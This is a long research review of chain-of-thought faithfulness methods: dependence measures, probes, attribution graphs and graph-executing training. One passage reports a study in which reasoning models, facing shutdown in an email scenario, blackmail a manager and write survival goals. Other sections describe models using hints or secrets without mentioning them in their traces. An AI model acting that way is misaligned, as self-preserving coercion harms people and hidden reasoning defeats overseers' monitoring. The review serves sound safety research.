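The best argument for trusting traces applies to hard problems. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. If a problem needs more sequential steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* calls the text a "bottleneck" that everything passed from one stage to the next must go through. Lanham and colleagues found support for this in 2023 when they replaced traces with rows of dots of various lengths. The extra computing time alone didn't make the model more accurate than it was with no trace.

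METR, which evaluates AI systems, takes a similar view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. It treats the trace more as a scratchpad for memory and planning than as a story about the model's reasoning. It argues that safety work may not require a trace to represent every step.

In most experiments, the model can use the hint without a scratchpad, because it only has to copy an answer. A commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* raised this objection in 2025 and expected harder tasks to give better results. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested this on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Some hints stated a wrong answer, and others required a calculation to find it.

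When given plain hints, all 11 models chose the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint more often than they would have chosen that answer by chance. The excess ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was highest for GPT-5.5. For hints that needed a calculation, the excess was never more than about 5 points, and models that used such a hint generally wrote out the calculation. This repeats an earlier result by Emmons and colleagues, who had tested only Gemini models. Dhoot cautions that the models may have ignored the harder hints because they couldn't decode them or weren't inclined to, so the low rate of unmentioned use doesn't show that the models are generally open about their reasoning.

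Reasoning models don't always need their traces to reach an answer, even on questions that seem to require reasoning. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues studied analytical and commonsense questions, where a trace often adds little accuracy. Models trained to imitate a reasoning model's output relied heavily on the trace, while reasoning models themselves often wrote it to justify an answer they had already reached.

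A valid graph is better evidence of how the model got its answer if the model needed to write the steps down to reach it. An auditor can test this by asking for the answer with no trace. If the model gives $52 immediately, the seven statements may be a write-up of an answer it already had. If it fails without a trace and succeeds with one, writing the steps probably helped it reach the answer, but the test doesn't show which of the written links it used.

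The result of this test can differ between models. Dhoot found that most of the 11 models tested needed a trace to multiply multi-digit numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not.

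## Do the written links match what the model depends on?

Asking a model for its answer without a trace shows whether the answer depends on the trace at all. To test a single link, researchers change one earlier step and measure the effect on a later one. In the pen problem, the graph links "36 pens" to "26 left". If the model used that link, hiding the 36 should make it less likely to write 26.

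The size of the change is called the predictive dependence of the later step on the earlier one. We can measure it from the model's next-token probabilities without interpreting the text, which makes it a useful check on a graph that an extractor has drawn from the wording.

### Hiding a step, or writing on without it

The first method is masking. Researchers run the model over a finished trace twice, and in the second run they block its attention to one earlier step, i, so that later text can't draw on that step directly. They then compare the two sets of probabilities for each token of a later step, j:

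D(i → j) = average over the tokens of j of KL(p with i visible ‖ p with i hidden)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Karim and colleagues used to compare a claim's probability with and without its evidence. A result of 0 means that hiding step i made no difference to step j.

In the second method, resampling, researchers cut the trace off just before a step and have the model continue from there many times. They compare the continuations that contain the step with those that don't. This also captures indirect effects, because everything after the cut can change.

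Resampling and masking can give different results for the same step. Suppose the model nearly always reaches 36 pens eventually, whatever it writes first. Resampling would then show that the sentence "36 pens" has almost no effect on the $52, although masking might show that "26 left" depends heavily on that sentence.

### Thought Anchors

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used both methods on a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They chose ten problems from the MATH competition set that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences each.

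For the resampling, they generated 100 continuations from the start of each sentence. The counterfactual importance of a sentence S is

KL(answers when the model writes something different ‖ answers when it writes S)

A replacement counts as different from S only if a separate program rates the two as less similar in meaning than the median pair of sentences. Without this filter, many replacements would be paraphrases of S.

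In resampling tests, sentences that set out a plan, or that express doubt and backtrack, affected the final answer more than sentences that calculate or recall facts. An older method, which interrupts the trace after each sentence and makes the model answer, ranked calculations highest. The results probably differ because an earlier plan often determines what the model will calculate, and resampling traces the answer back to that plan, while interruption traces it to the line where the result appears.

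One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first works toward 5 × 4 = 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. In sentence 13 the model starts converting the number to decimal, and far more of the continuations from there reach the right answer. Forcing an immediate answer at that point doesn't reveal this change, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

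Masking revealed some sensible long-range links in the same trace. Sentence 12, where the model decides to recheck the 20, had a marked effect on sentence 43, where it notices the discrepancy between 19 and 20, and on sentence 66, where it explains the discrepancy. The decimal value in sentence 32 affected the later decision to verify it and the confirmation that followed. A human annotator would probably draw most of these links too.

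Over all 20 traces, though, the two methods agreed only weakly about which sentences affect which. The rank correlation between their scores averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this agreement substantial, given that masking measures direct effects, resampling measures total effects, and resampling is noisy. Those are fair reasons to expect imperfect agreement, but an auditor who ranked a trace's links by one method would still get a very different ranking from the other.

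They also point out that masking gives the model input unlike anything it normally receives, and that it can miss a conclusion's dependence on one cause when another cause would be sufficient. In the pen problem, for example, if the model can work out 26 from the question as easily as from the 36, hiding the 36 may change little even if the model normally uses it.

### Sentences that come back

Resampling has a similar problem, because a model may drop an idea and then write it again a few lines later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore also measures a sentence's effect using only continuations in which its content never reappears. It defines a sentence's resilience as the number of interventions needed to keep that content out.

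They tried this on a scenario in which a model handling a company's email reads that the manager about to shut it down is having an affair. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" stopped reappearing after about one to four interventions, and removing them hardly changed the decision, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which the model planned the threat had a larger effect.

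An extractor would probably record the survival goal as a premise of the threat. That link is plausible, but the threat may depend little on the written goal. Macar and colleagues call the finding suggestive, not definitive. The emails about the shutdown also stay in the model's input, so the model could act on the survival goal without writing it down.

They also found that the source of a replacement sentence matters. When they inserted handwritten expressions of doubt, or sentences from other traces, the rate of blackmail changed little. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. The model tends to ignore or overwrite text that doesn't fit, so experiments with handwritten edits, such as those of Lanham and colleagues, may underestimate how much a model depends on its trace. This seems to apply less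 to mathematics, where 9% of handwritten insertions had no effect on the text that followed, compared with 32% of the model's own sentences.

Resampling also takes a lot of compute. At 100 continuations per sentence, a trace of 144 sentences requires 14,400 continuations. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) uses a measure of influence between steps that needs less compute. It measures how sensitive a later step's probabilities are to small changes in the numbers that represent an earlier step, which takes one backward pass through the model for each later step.

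### ReasoningFlow's links against masking scores

Lee and colleagues tested whether masking scores match written links. They calculated the scores for traces by QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics and science questions, then used the highest-scoring pairs of nodes to predict the links in the traces' ReasoningFlow graphs. The predictions were better than random guessing but, for both models and both kinds of question, not significantly better than linking each node to the few nodes just before it, a rule that ignores both the text and the model.

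That rule is a strong competitor because premises usually are close by. The automatic annotator's prompt includes this fact, which may have strengthened the tendency to link nearby steps. Masking scores also tend to be higher for neighbouring steps. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that hiding a step changed the next one by an average divergence of 0.75 to 1.42, depending on how the model was trained, and that the effect fell sharply with distance. Two lists made up mostly of neighbouring steps will overlap even if they have nothing else in common.

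One explanation for the poor match is that masking scores are noisy. In a sentence of twenty tokens, only one number may depend on the premise, while the other tokens depend on grammar and the wording of the previous line. Repetition makes the scores less reliable still. If a model writes "36 pens", repeats it forty lines later and then uses it, hiding the original may have little effect because the copy is still visible. ReasoningFlow's annotators link to the original, so the true link would get a low score.

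Annotation errors are another possible cause, because the comparison with hand annotations showed that individual links in these graphs are unreliable. Lee and colleagues examined 30 pairs that had masking scores in the top 0.01% but no link in the graph. In seven cases the annotation was wrong. In the other 23, the two nodes were either clearly unconnected or connected only through other nodes.

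Annotation errors therefore don't explain most of these mismatches, but the 23 include two quite different kinds. If the $52 depended directly on the 36 pens, the graph would still connect them indirectly, through the 26. But if it depended on an abandoned calculation, that influence would be missing from the graph entirely. The check also covers only strong dependence where the graph has no link, so it doesn't explain why many links had weak scores.

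Lee and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the structure of the text and the model's causal dependencies really differ. This may well be true, but noisy scores would produce the same result. Masking agrees only weakly with resampling, another causal method, so there is little reason to expect it to match a graph drawn from the text. A fairer test would compare linked and unlinked pairs at the same distance. If the linked pairs still scored no higher, the case for a real difference would be much stronger.

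### Dependence within and beyond the premises

Liu and colleagues avoid ranking thousands of pairs by hiding everything except a step's premises at once. They call these premises, again a minimal set, the step's semantic support, and use DeepSeek V4 Pro to extract them. The model under study then predicts the step's words in three contexts: the question alone, the question with the premises, and the question with the whole trace so far.

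This gives two quantities for each step:

- D1 = sum over the step's tokens of KL(p with the whole trace ‖ p with the premises)
- D2 = sum over the step's tokens of KL(p with the premises ‖ p with the question alone)

D2 is the dependence that the premises explain, and D1 is the dependence beyond them. The step's unfaithfulness is the share beyond them:

unfaithfulness = D1 / (D1 + D2)

Suppose the model is about to write the number in "26 left", and these are its probabilities for "26":

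| What the model sees | Probability of "26" |
|---|---|
| The question | 0.16 |
| The question and "36 pens" | 0.80 |
| The question and the whole trace so far | 0.995 |

If we treat every other token as a single alternative, D2 is 0.80 ln(0.80/0.16) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.84), which is 1.0. The same calculation for the last two rows gives a D1 of 0.2. The unfaithfulness is 0.2/1.2, or 0.17. The 26 depends mostly on the 36 pens, as the graph indicates, but something else in the trace made it even more likely. That might be an earlier guess at the number, or just a line that showed how the model lays out its sums.

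To score a whole trace, Liu and colleagues add up D1 and D2 over all the steps and the final answer, then take the ratio. They also calculate an answer-level score from the tokens of the final answer alone.

This is a narrower idea than a faithful trace. The question appears in all three contexts, so neither D1 nor D2 measures dependence on the question. If the question includes a user's guess of $52 and the model copies it, the answer may be nearly certain in every context. D1 and D2 would then both be close to 0, and their ratio would depend on tiny differences.

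A second score, inefficiency, is the share of D1 + D2 that belongs to off-path steps, as identified by the backward search described earlier. On MATH problems whose traces had such steps, Qwen3-30B, a model without long-reasoning training, averaged 35.6%. The figure fell to 17.7% with a prompt to avoid digressions and rose to 48.5% with a prompt to develop the off-path parts further.

Inefficiency doesn't measure wasted text. In the pen problem, the false start about the $20 from the ten pens already sold uses only facts from the question and depends on no earlier step, so it would add almost nothing to the inefficiency score. If the final answer depended on that $20 without a written link to it, this would count towards the answer's unfaithfulness, not towards inefficiency.

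Liu and colleagues also deleted the off-path steps and had the models answer again. Accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten model-dataset combinations. This supports the backward search, at least for short, orderly traces like these, because most of the steps it classed as off-path had little effect on accuracy.

### Giving the model a secret

To test the unfaithfulness score, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B private information and told it not to mention it. In one condition, the prompt stated that an expert considered a certain answer correct. In another, it contained an outline of subgoals. The answer and the subgoals both came from the model's own earlier response to the same question. The problems came from MATH, from a second mathematics set called Omni-MATH-2, and from 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. These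 were the average unfaithfulness scores:

| Dataset and score | No secret | Secret answer | Secret subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, answer | 3.1% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| MATH, whole trace | 17.7% | 17.2% | 18.9% |
| Omni-MATH-2, answer | 2.9% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Omni-MATH-2, whole trace | 19.7% | 19.6% | 20.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, answer | 5.5% | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, whole trace | 26.0% | 24.2% | 32.8% |

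The secret answer raised the answer-level score on all three datasets, and the secret subgoals raised the whole-trace score, most clearly on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Liu and colleagues had predicted this pattern and conclude that the measure can locate hidden dependence. The pattern is encouraging, but the secret answer didn't raise the whole-trace score, and lowered it on 2WikiMultiHopQA. An auditor using that score on 2WikiMultiHopQA would rate traces written with a secret answer as slightly more faithful than those written without one.

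It is also unclear how much hidden dependence there was to find, because the model had already reached the same answer by itself and may often have ignored the expert. The answer-level score could also rise for a different reason. If the secret counts as part of the question, the model can predict the answer from the question alone, which shrinks D2 and raises the ratio even if D1 stays the same. Separate results for D1 and D2 would help to settle this, but Liu and colleagues give only the ratio for these tests.

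In a third condition, the supposed expert said that the model's earlier answer was wrong, and Liu and colleagues looked at cases where the model then changed its answer. The largest effect of all was on a smaller model, Ministral-3-8B, on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Its answer-level score rose from 14.8% to 32.6%, and its whole-trace score from 22.1% to 32.1%. For Qwen3-30B on MATH, the answer-level score rose only from 0.8% to 1.3%, well within the margin of error.

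### Uncertain answers and wrong answers

The answer-level score was consistently higher when the model was less certain of its answer. Liu and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more tokens. The rank correlation between the score and entropy ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across the models and datasets, and from 0.48 to 0.88 for D1 alone.

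Part of this correlation may come from how the measure is defined. If a model is sure of its answer both with the whole trace and with the premises alone, the two sets of probabilities are nearly the same and D1 is close to 0. When the model is uncertain, the rest of the trace can shift the probabilities more. The correlation weakened for steps further from the answer and sometimes became negative. The whole-trace score had no clear relation to uncertainty about the answer.

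Neither score reliably indicated a wrong answer. For Qwen3-30B, the answer-level score tended to be slightly lower for wrong answers on the two mathematics datasets and higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA. D2 was more consistent for this model, with wrong answers depending more on their premises than right ones did on all three datasets. Difficulty could explain this, because a model is likely to get an easy question right and can often predict the answer without its steps, which makes D2 small. The relation between D2 and wrong answers was weaker in the other models.

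### What else changes the score

A step's dependence on text beyond its listed premises may be harmless. Suppose an early step introduces n for the number of pens left, and a later step writes "n = 26". The naming step doesn't help to derive the number, so the extractor has no reason to list it as a premise. But the model is less likely to write "n" when that step is hidden, so D1 goes up. Liu and colleagues leave out fixed labels such as "Step 1" and "Result:", but they score all the wording in between.

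Deleting text also creates an unnatural trace. In theory, the probability of a step given only its premises is an average over everything else the model might have written. Calculating that would take far too long, so Liu and colleagues approximate it by giving the model the premises with the other steps deleted. Some of D1 may therefore come from the model's response to the gaps.

Even the order of the steps affects the score. Liu and colleagues reordered the steps in traces, keeping every premise before its conclusion so that the graph stayed the same. On a scale from 0 (the most faithful order) to 1 (the least), Qwen3-30B's own order on MATH averaged 0.45 for the whole-trace score and 0.62 for the answer-level score. They conclude that the model has no strong preference for faithful orders. But the other orders received similar scores even though the model never wrote them, which suggests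 that the measure depends as much on how a model reads a trace as on how it produced one.

The format of the trace affected the answer-level score more than a secret answer did. In the main tests, the model had to write numbered steps, each with a subgoal, some reasoning and a result. On MATH, these formatted traces averaged 5.0% with a secret answer, while freely written traces averaged 9.2% without one. This comparison is rough because the averages cover different sets of questions. Adding a secret answer to the free format doubled the score to 18.5%, so the secret's effect doesn't depend on the required format.

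The subgoal results are less secure. Liu and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash redraw the graphs for MATH. The three extractors agreed closely, with pairwise F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.95, though they could still share mistakes. With GPT-6.1 Terra's graphs, the secret answer still raised the answer-level score from 2.8% to 4.8%, but the secret subgoals raised the whole-trace score only from 19.7% to 19.8%. Liu and colleagues describe the results as consistent with their main conclusions, which is true for the secret answer but not really for the subgoals on MATH. They didn't repeat the test on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the subgoals had the largest effect.

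### Could it flag a single trace?

An auditor who has only one trace can't compare it with a version without the secret. A whole-trace score of 19% on MATH is only slightly above the average for traces without a secret, and the answer-level scores vary too much for a two-point shift to be noticeable.

The published standard errors allow a rough estimate of how much scores vary between traces. The standard error of the answer-level score on MATH without a secret is 0.26 percentage points. If that score were an average over 1,000 traces, the standard deviation across traces would be about 8 points (0.26 × √1000), more than four times the shift that the secret answer caused. With only 100 traces, it would be 2.6 points, still larger than the shift.

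The scores for single steps are also unlikely to reveal one sentence responsible for a biased answer. Macar and colleagues took traces that a model had written after seeing a hint it never mentioned, and moved parts of them into a prompt without the hint. The hinted answer usually became more likely gradually as they included more of the trace, because the hint had slightly influenced many sentences.

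The measure is better suited to comparing groups of traces from the same model, with the same task, format and extractor. Within one trace, an auditor could use a high D1 to choose which steps to read first, then hide the other earlier steps one at a time to find which one is responsible. If that step only supplied the letter n, the dependence is harmless. If it contains an early guess at the answer, the auditor has found a dependence that the graph leaves out.

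## Can the same graph be found inside the model?

Masking and resampling measure how text affects later text. Researchers can also look for the graph in the numbers the model computes as it reads and writes. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of often several thousand numbers that later layers can use when processing that token and the ones after it. If the model organises the pen problem in the same way as the written links, its hidden states might encode that "26 left" comes after "36 pens" and before "$52".

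The usual tool for such a search is a linear probe. Researchers record hidden states for many examples, then fit a weighted sum of the numbers to predict some property, such as how far into an argument a statement comes:

prediction = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, and w and b are the fitted weights. If the probe works on new examples, the hidden states contain information about that property. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, quotes a warning that a more complex probe may infer things the network doesn't use. This is one reason to keep probes simple.

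Even a simple probe doesn't establish that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, notes that hidden states can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Researchers can try removing the information, but *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) argues that this is conclusive only when the model can still do the task, which shows that it didn't need the information. If the model fails, the removal may have damaged something else.

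### Looking for a proof in the hidden states

Zhong, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *From Chains to DAGs*, used logic problems from ProofWriter, a collection of short theories with known proofs. (They later revised the study as *LLMs Think with DAGs*.) One theory includes the fact that Fiona is cold and rules such as "All smart people are red", and the question is whether Fiona is nice. The proof looks like this:

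| Statement | Follows from | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| A. Fiona is cold. | given | 0 |
| B. Fiona is green. | A | 1 |
| C. Fiona is young. | B | 2 |
| D. Fiona is smart. | B and C | 3 |
| E. Fiona is red. | D | 4 |
| F. Fiona is nice. | B and E | 5 |

A statement's depth is measured along the longest path from it to the conclusion. B supports F directly but also through a chain of four links, so it counts as four links from the end. The distance between two statements is likewise the length of the longest path from one to the other.

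The model reads the whole theory followed by one statement from the proof, and the researchers average the hidden states of that statement's tokens. They train one probe to score deeper statements higher and another to predict the distance between two statements from the difference between their averages.

In Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, both probes worked best around layers 22 to 25 and slightly less well after that. Judging by the published charts, the rank correlation with the true values peaked at about 0.8 for depth and 0.6 for distance. The best layer also varied with a statement's depth, with earlier layers working best for early statements and later layers for late ones. Similarly, *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) examined a small network trained on a symbolic reasoning task and found that it climbs a tree one level per layer. The researchers worked out the mechanism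 in that network, but the probe results only suggest that Qwen3 may do something similar.

The probes did much worse in three controls. They recovered little when the model read a statement without the theory, scored close to chance when given word counts instead of hidden states, and lost almost all the signal when trained on shuffled depths and distances. The probes therefore depend on how the model processes a statement in context. However, the controls don't remove the cue that given facts appear word for word in the theory. A model can detect this repetition without reasoning, which would help separate premises from conclusions but not order the conclusions.

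### From depths and distances to links

Zhong and colleagues rebuilt the graph by linking two statements if their predicted distance and their difference in predicted depth were both below chosen cut-offs. Each link pointed from the shallower statement to the deeper one. At the best cut-offs, the F1 score for links was between 0.5 and 0.6 on their chart. It stayed high over a wide range of generous cut-offs, which they take as a sign of robustness.

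Another possible explanation is that the cut-offs are generous enough for the program to link nearly every pair. In the revised study, 6,598 of the 17,904 pairs of test statements at different depths have a direct link. Linking all 17,904 pairs in the right order would give a precision of 37%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.54. The reconstruction may therefore show that the probes put statements in roughly the right order, but provide little evidence about which statements support which.

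Even perfect predictions of depth and distance wouldn't determine which statements are directly linked. In the Fiona proof, the longest path from B to F has four links, and so does the longest path from A to E. Only B and F are directly linked, but the depth and distance probes can't distinguish the two pairs. The revised study adds a third probe that predicts whether two statements have a direct link. Its reconstructions still include most of the true links, but also many false ones. In one example with six true links, the reconstruction at layer 22 included five of them and few false links, but the number of false links rose again in later layers.

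Across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the probes improved with model size, especially for distance. Training mattered much less than size. Probes on three trained variants of the 4-billion-parameter model, including one trained for long reasoning, did only slightly better than probes on the base model or about the same. Probe performance also peaked in the middle layers in four models from other families and in tests on GSM8K, where GPT-5 mini drew the reference graphs from worked solutions.

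The researchers also had a model answer the ProofWriter questions. It got 804 right and 230 wrong, and ran out of space on 862. The probes did better on the questions the model got right, but their scores overlapped a lot between the groups. Differences in difficulty could explain this, since some problems may be easier both to answer and to probe.

All of these reference graphs come from known proofs or solutions, not from what the model wrote. A model could have the textbook proof in its hidden states and write a different one.

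### A different kind of "reasoning graph"

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Reasoning*, also extract what they call reasoning graphs from hidden states, but these graphs don't link conclusions to their premises. They split each trace at line breaks, average the hidden states of each line, and sort all the lines from a dataset into 200 clusters, which are the graph's nodes. One cluster contains mostly multiplications, another mostly additions, and another mostly lines that begin with "Wait". Arrows join the clusters in the order the model visits them.

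An arrow from multiplication to subtraction therefore means only that a subtraction came next, not that it depends on the multiplication. The solution to the pen problem multiplies 3 by 12, subtracts 10, and multiplies 26 by 2. If both multiplications fall into the same cluster, the path returns to where it started and the graph has a cycle, even though the model hasn't reconsidered anything. The premise graph of the same solution has no cycle.

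Minegishi and colleagues found about five cycles per trace in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, and far fewer in its base model. They define a trace's cycle count as the most visits it makes to any one cluster, ignoring immediate repeats. The reasoning model's graphs also had a larger diameter, which is the longest of the shortest routes between nodes. The researchers connect the cycles with moments when the model rechecks its work, and some probably do come from rechecking. But reasoning models write longer traces, which have more chances to revisit a cluster, so length may explain part of the difference.

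Not every graph measure increased with model size. On AIME 2024, the share of traces with at least one cycle rose to 100% in the 14-billion-parameter model, then fell slightly in the 32-billion one, which was the most accurate. The researchers suspect that some of the 14-billion model's cycles came from its repeated switching between languages. The number of cycles and the graph diameter were both highest in the 32-billion model.

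### Judging a step from the computation behind it

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried to detect wrong steps without judging the text. They drew an attribution graph for each step, which traces how parts of the network influence what the model writes next. The model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the method has four stages:

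1. Each layer contains a block called an MLP, whose numbers are hard to interpret. The researchers train a replacement, called a transcoder, that imitates the block using at most 128 active features out of 131,072. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as multiplication.
2. At the last token of a step, a program starts from the model's predictions for the next token and traces influence backwards through the features to the input.
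3. The program keeps the parts responsible for about 80% of the influence and summarises them in statistics, such as how many features are active, how strongly, and how densely they are connected.
4. A classifier learns from labelled steps which statistics go with errors.

These nodes are features within a single prediction, not statements. "36 pens" would appear in such a graph only if it were in the input tokens or if some feature happened to represent it.

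The next table gives the AUC for telling wrong steps from right ones, where guessing would again score 0.5. The Boolean problems combine "true" and "false" with "and", "or" and "not". The rival methods used the model's output probabilities or hidden states.

| Tested on | Best rival | Trained on the same task | Trained on one other task | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.46–0.62 | 0.65 |
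| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.55–0.70 | 0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44–0.57 | 0.71 |

The method outperformed the other methods on every task it was trained on, but transferred poorly to other tasks. A classifier trained on Boolean expressions did worse than guessing on GSM8K. Training on all three tasks mostly solved this, although an auditor would still need labelled errors from each kind of problem.

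The scores also look less useful because errors are rare. Only 6.6% of the GSM8K steps were wrong. To catch 95% of them, the classifier would also flag about 80% of the right steps, so in 1,000 steps it would catch 63 errors and raise about 740 false alarms. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a scientific instrument and say that it takes too much computing power to be a practical checker. They also discarded every step after the first error in a trace, because people disagreed about how to label those steps, so the classifier was never tested on accumulation errors such as the 28 pens calculated from a wrong 38.

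Two further results suggest that the shape of the graph explains only part of the classifier's ability to predict errors. On arithmetic, leaving out the statistics about connections lowered the AUC only from 0.92 to 0.91, while leaving out those about the features' strength and influence lowered it to 0.88. On GSM8K, graphs taken just before the model wrote a step predicted errors just as well as graphs taken after it. The classifier may partly be recognising hard problems rather than faults in how the model computed the step.

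The most direct evidence comes from changing features inside the model. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9, then multiplied the 14 by 7 too early. The researchers found a very active feature in the last layer that was associated with multiplication and set it to zero. The model then added 7 to get 21 and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature. The multiplication feature clearly helped to cause the first error, but it acts at the end of the computation, so switching it off doesn't explain why the model failed to follow the brackets.

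*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) used an attribution graph to find out why a reasoning model wrote "Wait" in a mathematics problem. In a graph of the text, such a word usually introduces a doubt or a check. The largest contributors to "Wait" inside the model were features that promote backtracking words, and the attribution graph had no features for checking or uncertainty. This was one case, and the word may still have reflected a real doubt. The attribution graph covered only what differs between the reasoning model and its base model, so the doubt could have come from the parts they share.

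### What would count as a match?

To test the link from "36 pens" to "26 left", researchers could let the model solve the problem in its own words and find the internal state that represents the 36 just before the model writes the 26. Then they would change that state to represent 40. If the model uses the link, it should write that 30 pens are left and that they bring in $60 at $2 each. Changing the state that represents the price should not affect the 26. If the model instead computes 3 × 12 − 10 in one step, changing the 36 should not affect the 26, but changing the 12 should.

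In an early study, *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) recovered small reasoning trees from the attention patterns of GPT-2 and LLaMA 7B. Accuracy fell significantly when they removed the attention heads their probe had identified, so the model was using those heads. But on ProofWriter they kept only trees with at most one level of inference and left out problems with more than one valid tree, so those tests couldn't show which of several derivations a model follows. The models also answered in a single token, so there was no written reasoning to compare with the trees.

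Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, two small models not trained in reasoning, using problems from GSM8K. They ran each model with two prompts, the first containing three worked solutions followed by the problem and the second containing only the problem. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features, to copy features from the first run into the second. This made the right answer more likely in the larger model but had no reliable effect in the smaller one.

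This is a causal test, but not of a written argument, because the features came from a single layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Randomly chosen features often worked better than those that differed most between the runs, and Chen, Plaat and van Stein conclude that the useful information is spread widely. The features may also have carried something general from the worked examples, such as what an answer should look like.

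*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares a model's internal states with its written trace. On a set of factual questions, the two changed in more similar ways during faithful traces than during unfaithful ones, particularly near the end. The method represents the text by how often each token occurs, so it can compare content over time but not the links between statements.

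The revised study by Zhong and colleagues comes closest. As Qwen3-4B worked through a problem, they found where it had mentioned statements from the known proof. They then shifted the hidden states there slightly to make the probes' predictions fit the proof better, and let the model continue. On 363 problems from a group it had failed, the model got 47 right without the shift and 63 to 73 with it, depending on the settings.

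So the directions the probes found can affect the answer, which probing alone could not show. But the gain is modest, and the researchers computed each push from the correct proof, which the model doesn't have. The push may have helped by marking the relevant statements. It also adjusted depths, distances and links together, so the result doesn't show that the model used any particular link.

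## What happens when models are trained to write such graphs?

It is hard to show that a model used the links in a graph drawn from its text, so researchers can instead try to train a model that has to use them. If a program computes the answer from the graph, or if training rewards a model for relying on the premises it states, the graph might become the reasoning and not just a report of it. Researchers tried both approaches on small models in 2026.

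### Running the graph

Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, train models to write a graph that a program can execute. Each node is either a number from the question or an operation on earlier nodes. The pen problem would look like this:

```
[{"id": "boxes",   "type": "const", "value": 3},
 {"id": "per_box", "type": "const", "value": 12},
 {"id": "sold",    "type": "const", "value": 10},
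 {"id": "price",   "type": "const", "value": 2},
 {"id": "pens",   "type": "op", "op": "mul", "inputs": ["boxes", "per_box"]},
 {"id": "left",   "type": "op", "op": "sub", "inputs": ["pens", "sold"]},
 {"id": "income", "type": "op", "op": "mul", "inputs": ["left", "price"]}]
```

A program, rather than the model, calculates the values 36, 26 and 52. It works through the nodes in order and takes the value of the last one as the answer, so an arithmetic slip like 3 × 12 = 38 can't happen. The Semi-Structured Reasoning Models described earlier only imitate a program's log, without running a program.

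Training has two stages. The model first learns to imitate reference graphs, which GPT-4o wrote for the arithmetic problems. The researchers ran each graph to check that it gave the right answer. They also required the last node to be an operation, because otherwise a graph could state the answer as a plain number and leave the other nodes unused.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The researchers call it Graph-Based GRPO, after Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common method for training reasoning models. The model writes 16 graphs for each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. For arithmetic, the score is the sum of three rewards:

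| Reward | How the graph earns it |
|---|---|
| Style | 2 points for a well-formed graph, −2 otherwise |
| Correctness | 3 points for the right answer, 1 or 0.5 for a near miss, and between −0.5 and −2 for other failures |
| Overlap | 1 point for each value that also appears in the reference graph |

If the graph above is the reference, a model that reproduces it gets 2 + 3 + 7 = 12 points. A model that instead prices all 36 pens at $72 and subtracts $20 for the ten already sold gets 11, because only the four given numbers, the 36 and the 52 match the reference. The overlap reward therefore favours one derivation over another that is equally valid. It also seems unnecessary, at least on one set of word problems, where leaving it out changed one model's accuracy from 43.9% to 44.0%.

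For tasks where the model builds a proof, the rewards depend on whether it cites the same facts and draws the same links as the reference proof.

### Accuracy and length

Senatorov and colleagues trained four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. These are the average scores, in percent:

| Task | Imitating written solutions | Imitating graphs | Reinforcement learning with ordinary text | Graph-Based GRPO |
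|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K+ | 24 | 33 | 8 | 35 |
| iGSM | 49 | 47 | 32 | 59 |
| MATH | 40 | 14 | 61 | 19 |
| EntailmentBank | 4 | 9 | 0 | 13 |
| ProofWriter | 48 | 48 | 10 | 61 |

Graph-Based GRPO beat plain imitation of graphs on all five tasks and had the highest average on every task but MATH. The comparisons with ordinary text are less clear, for reasons that vary by task.

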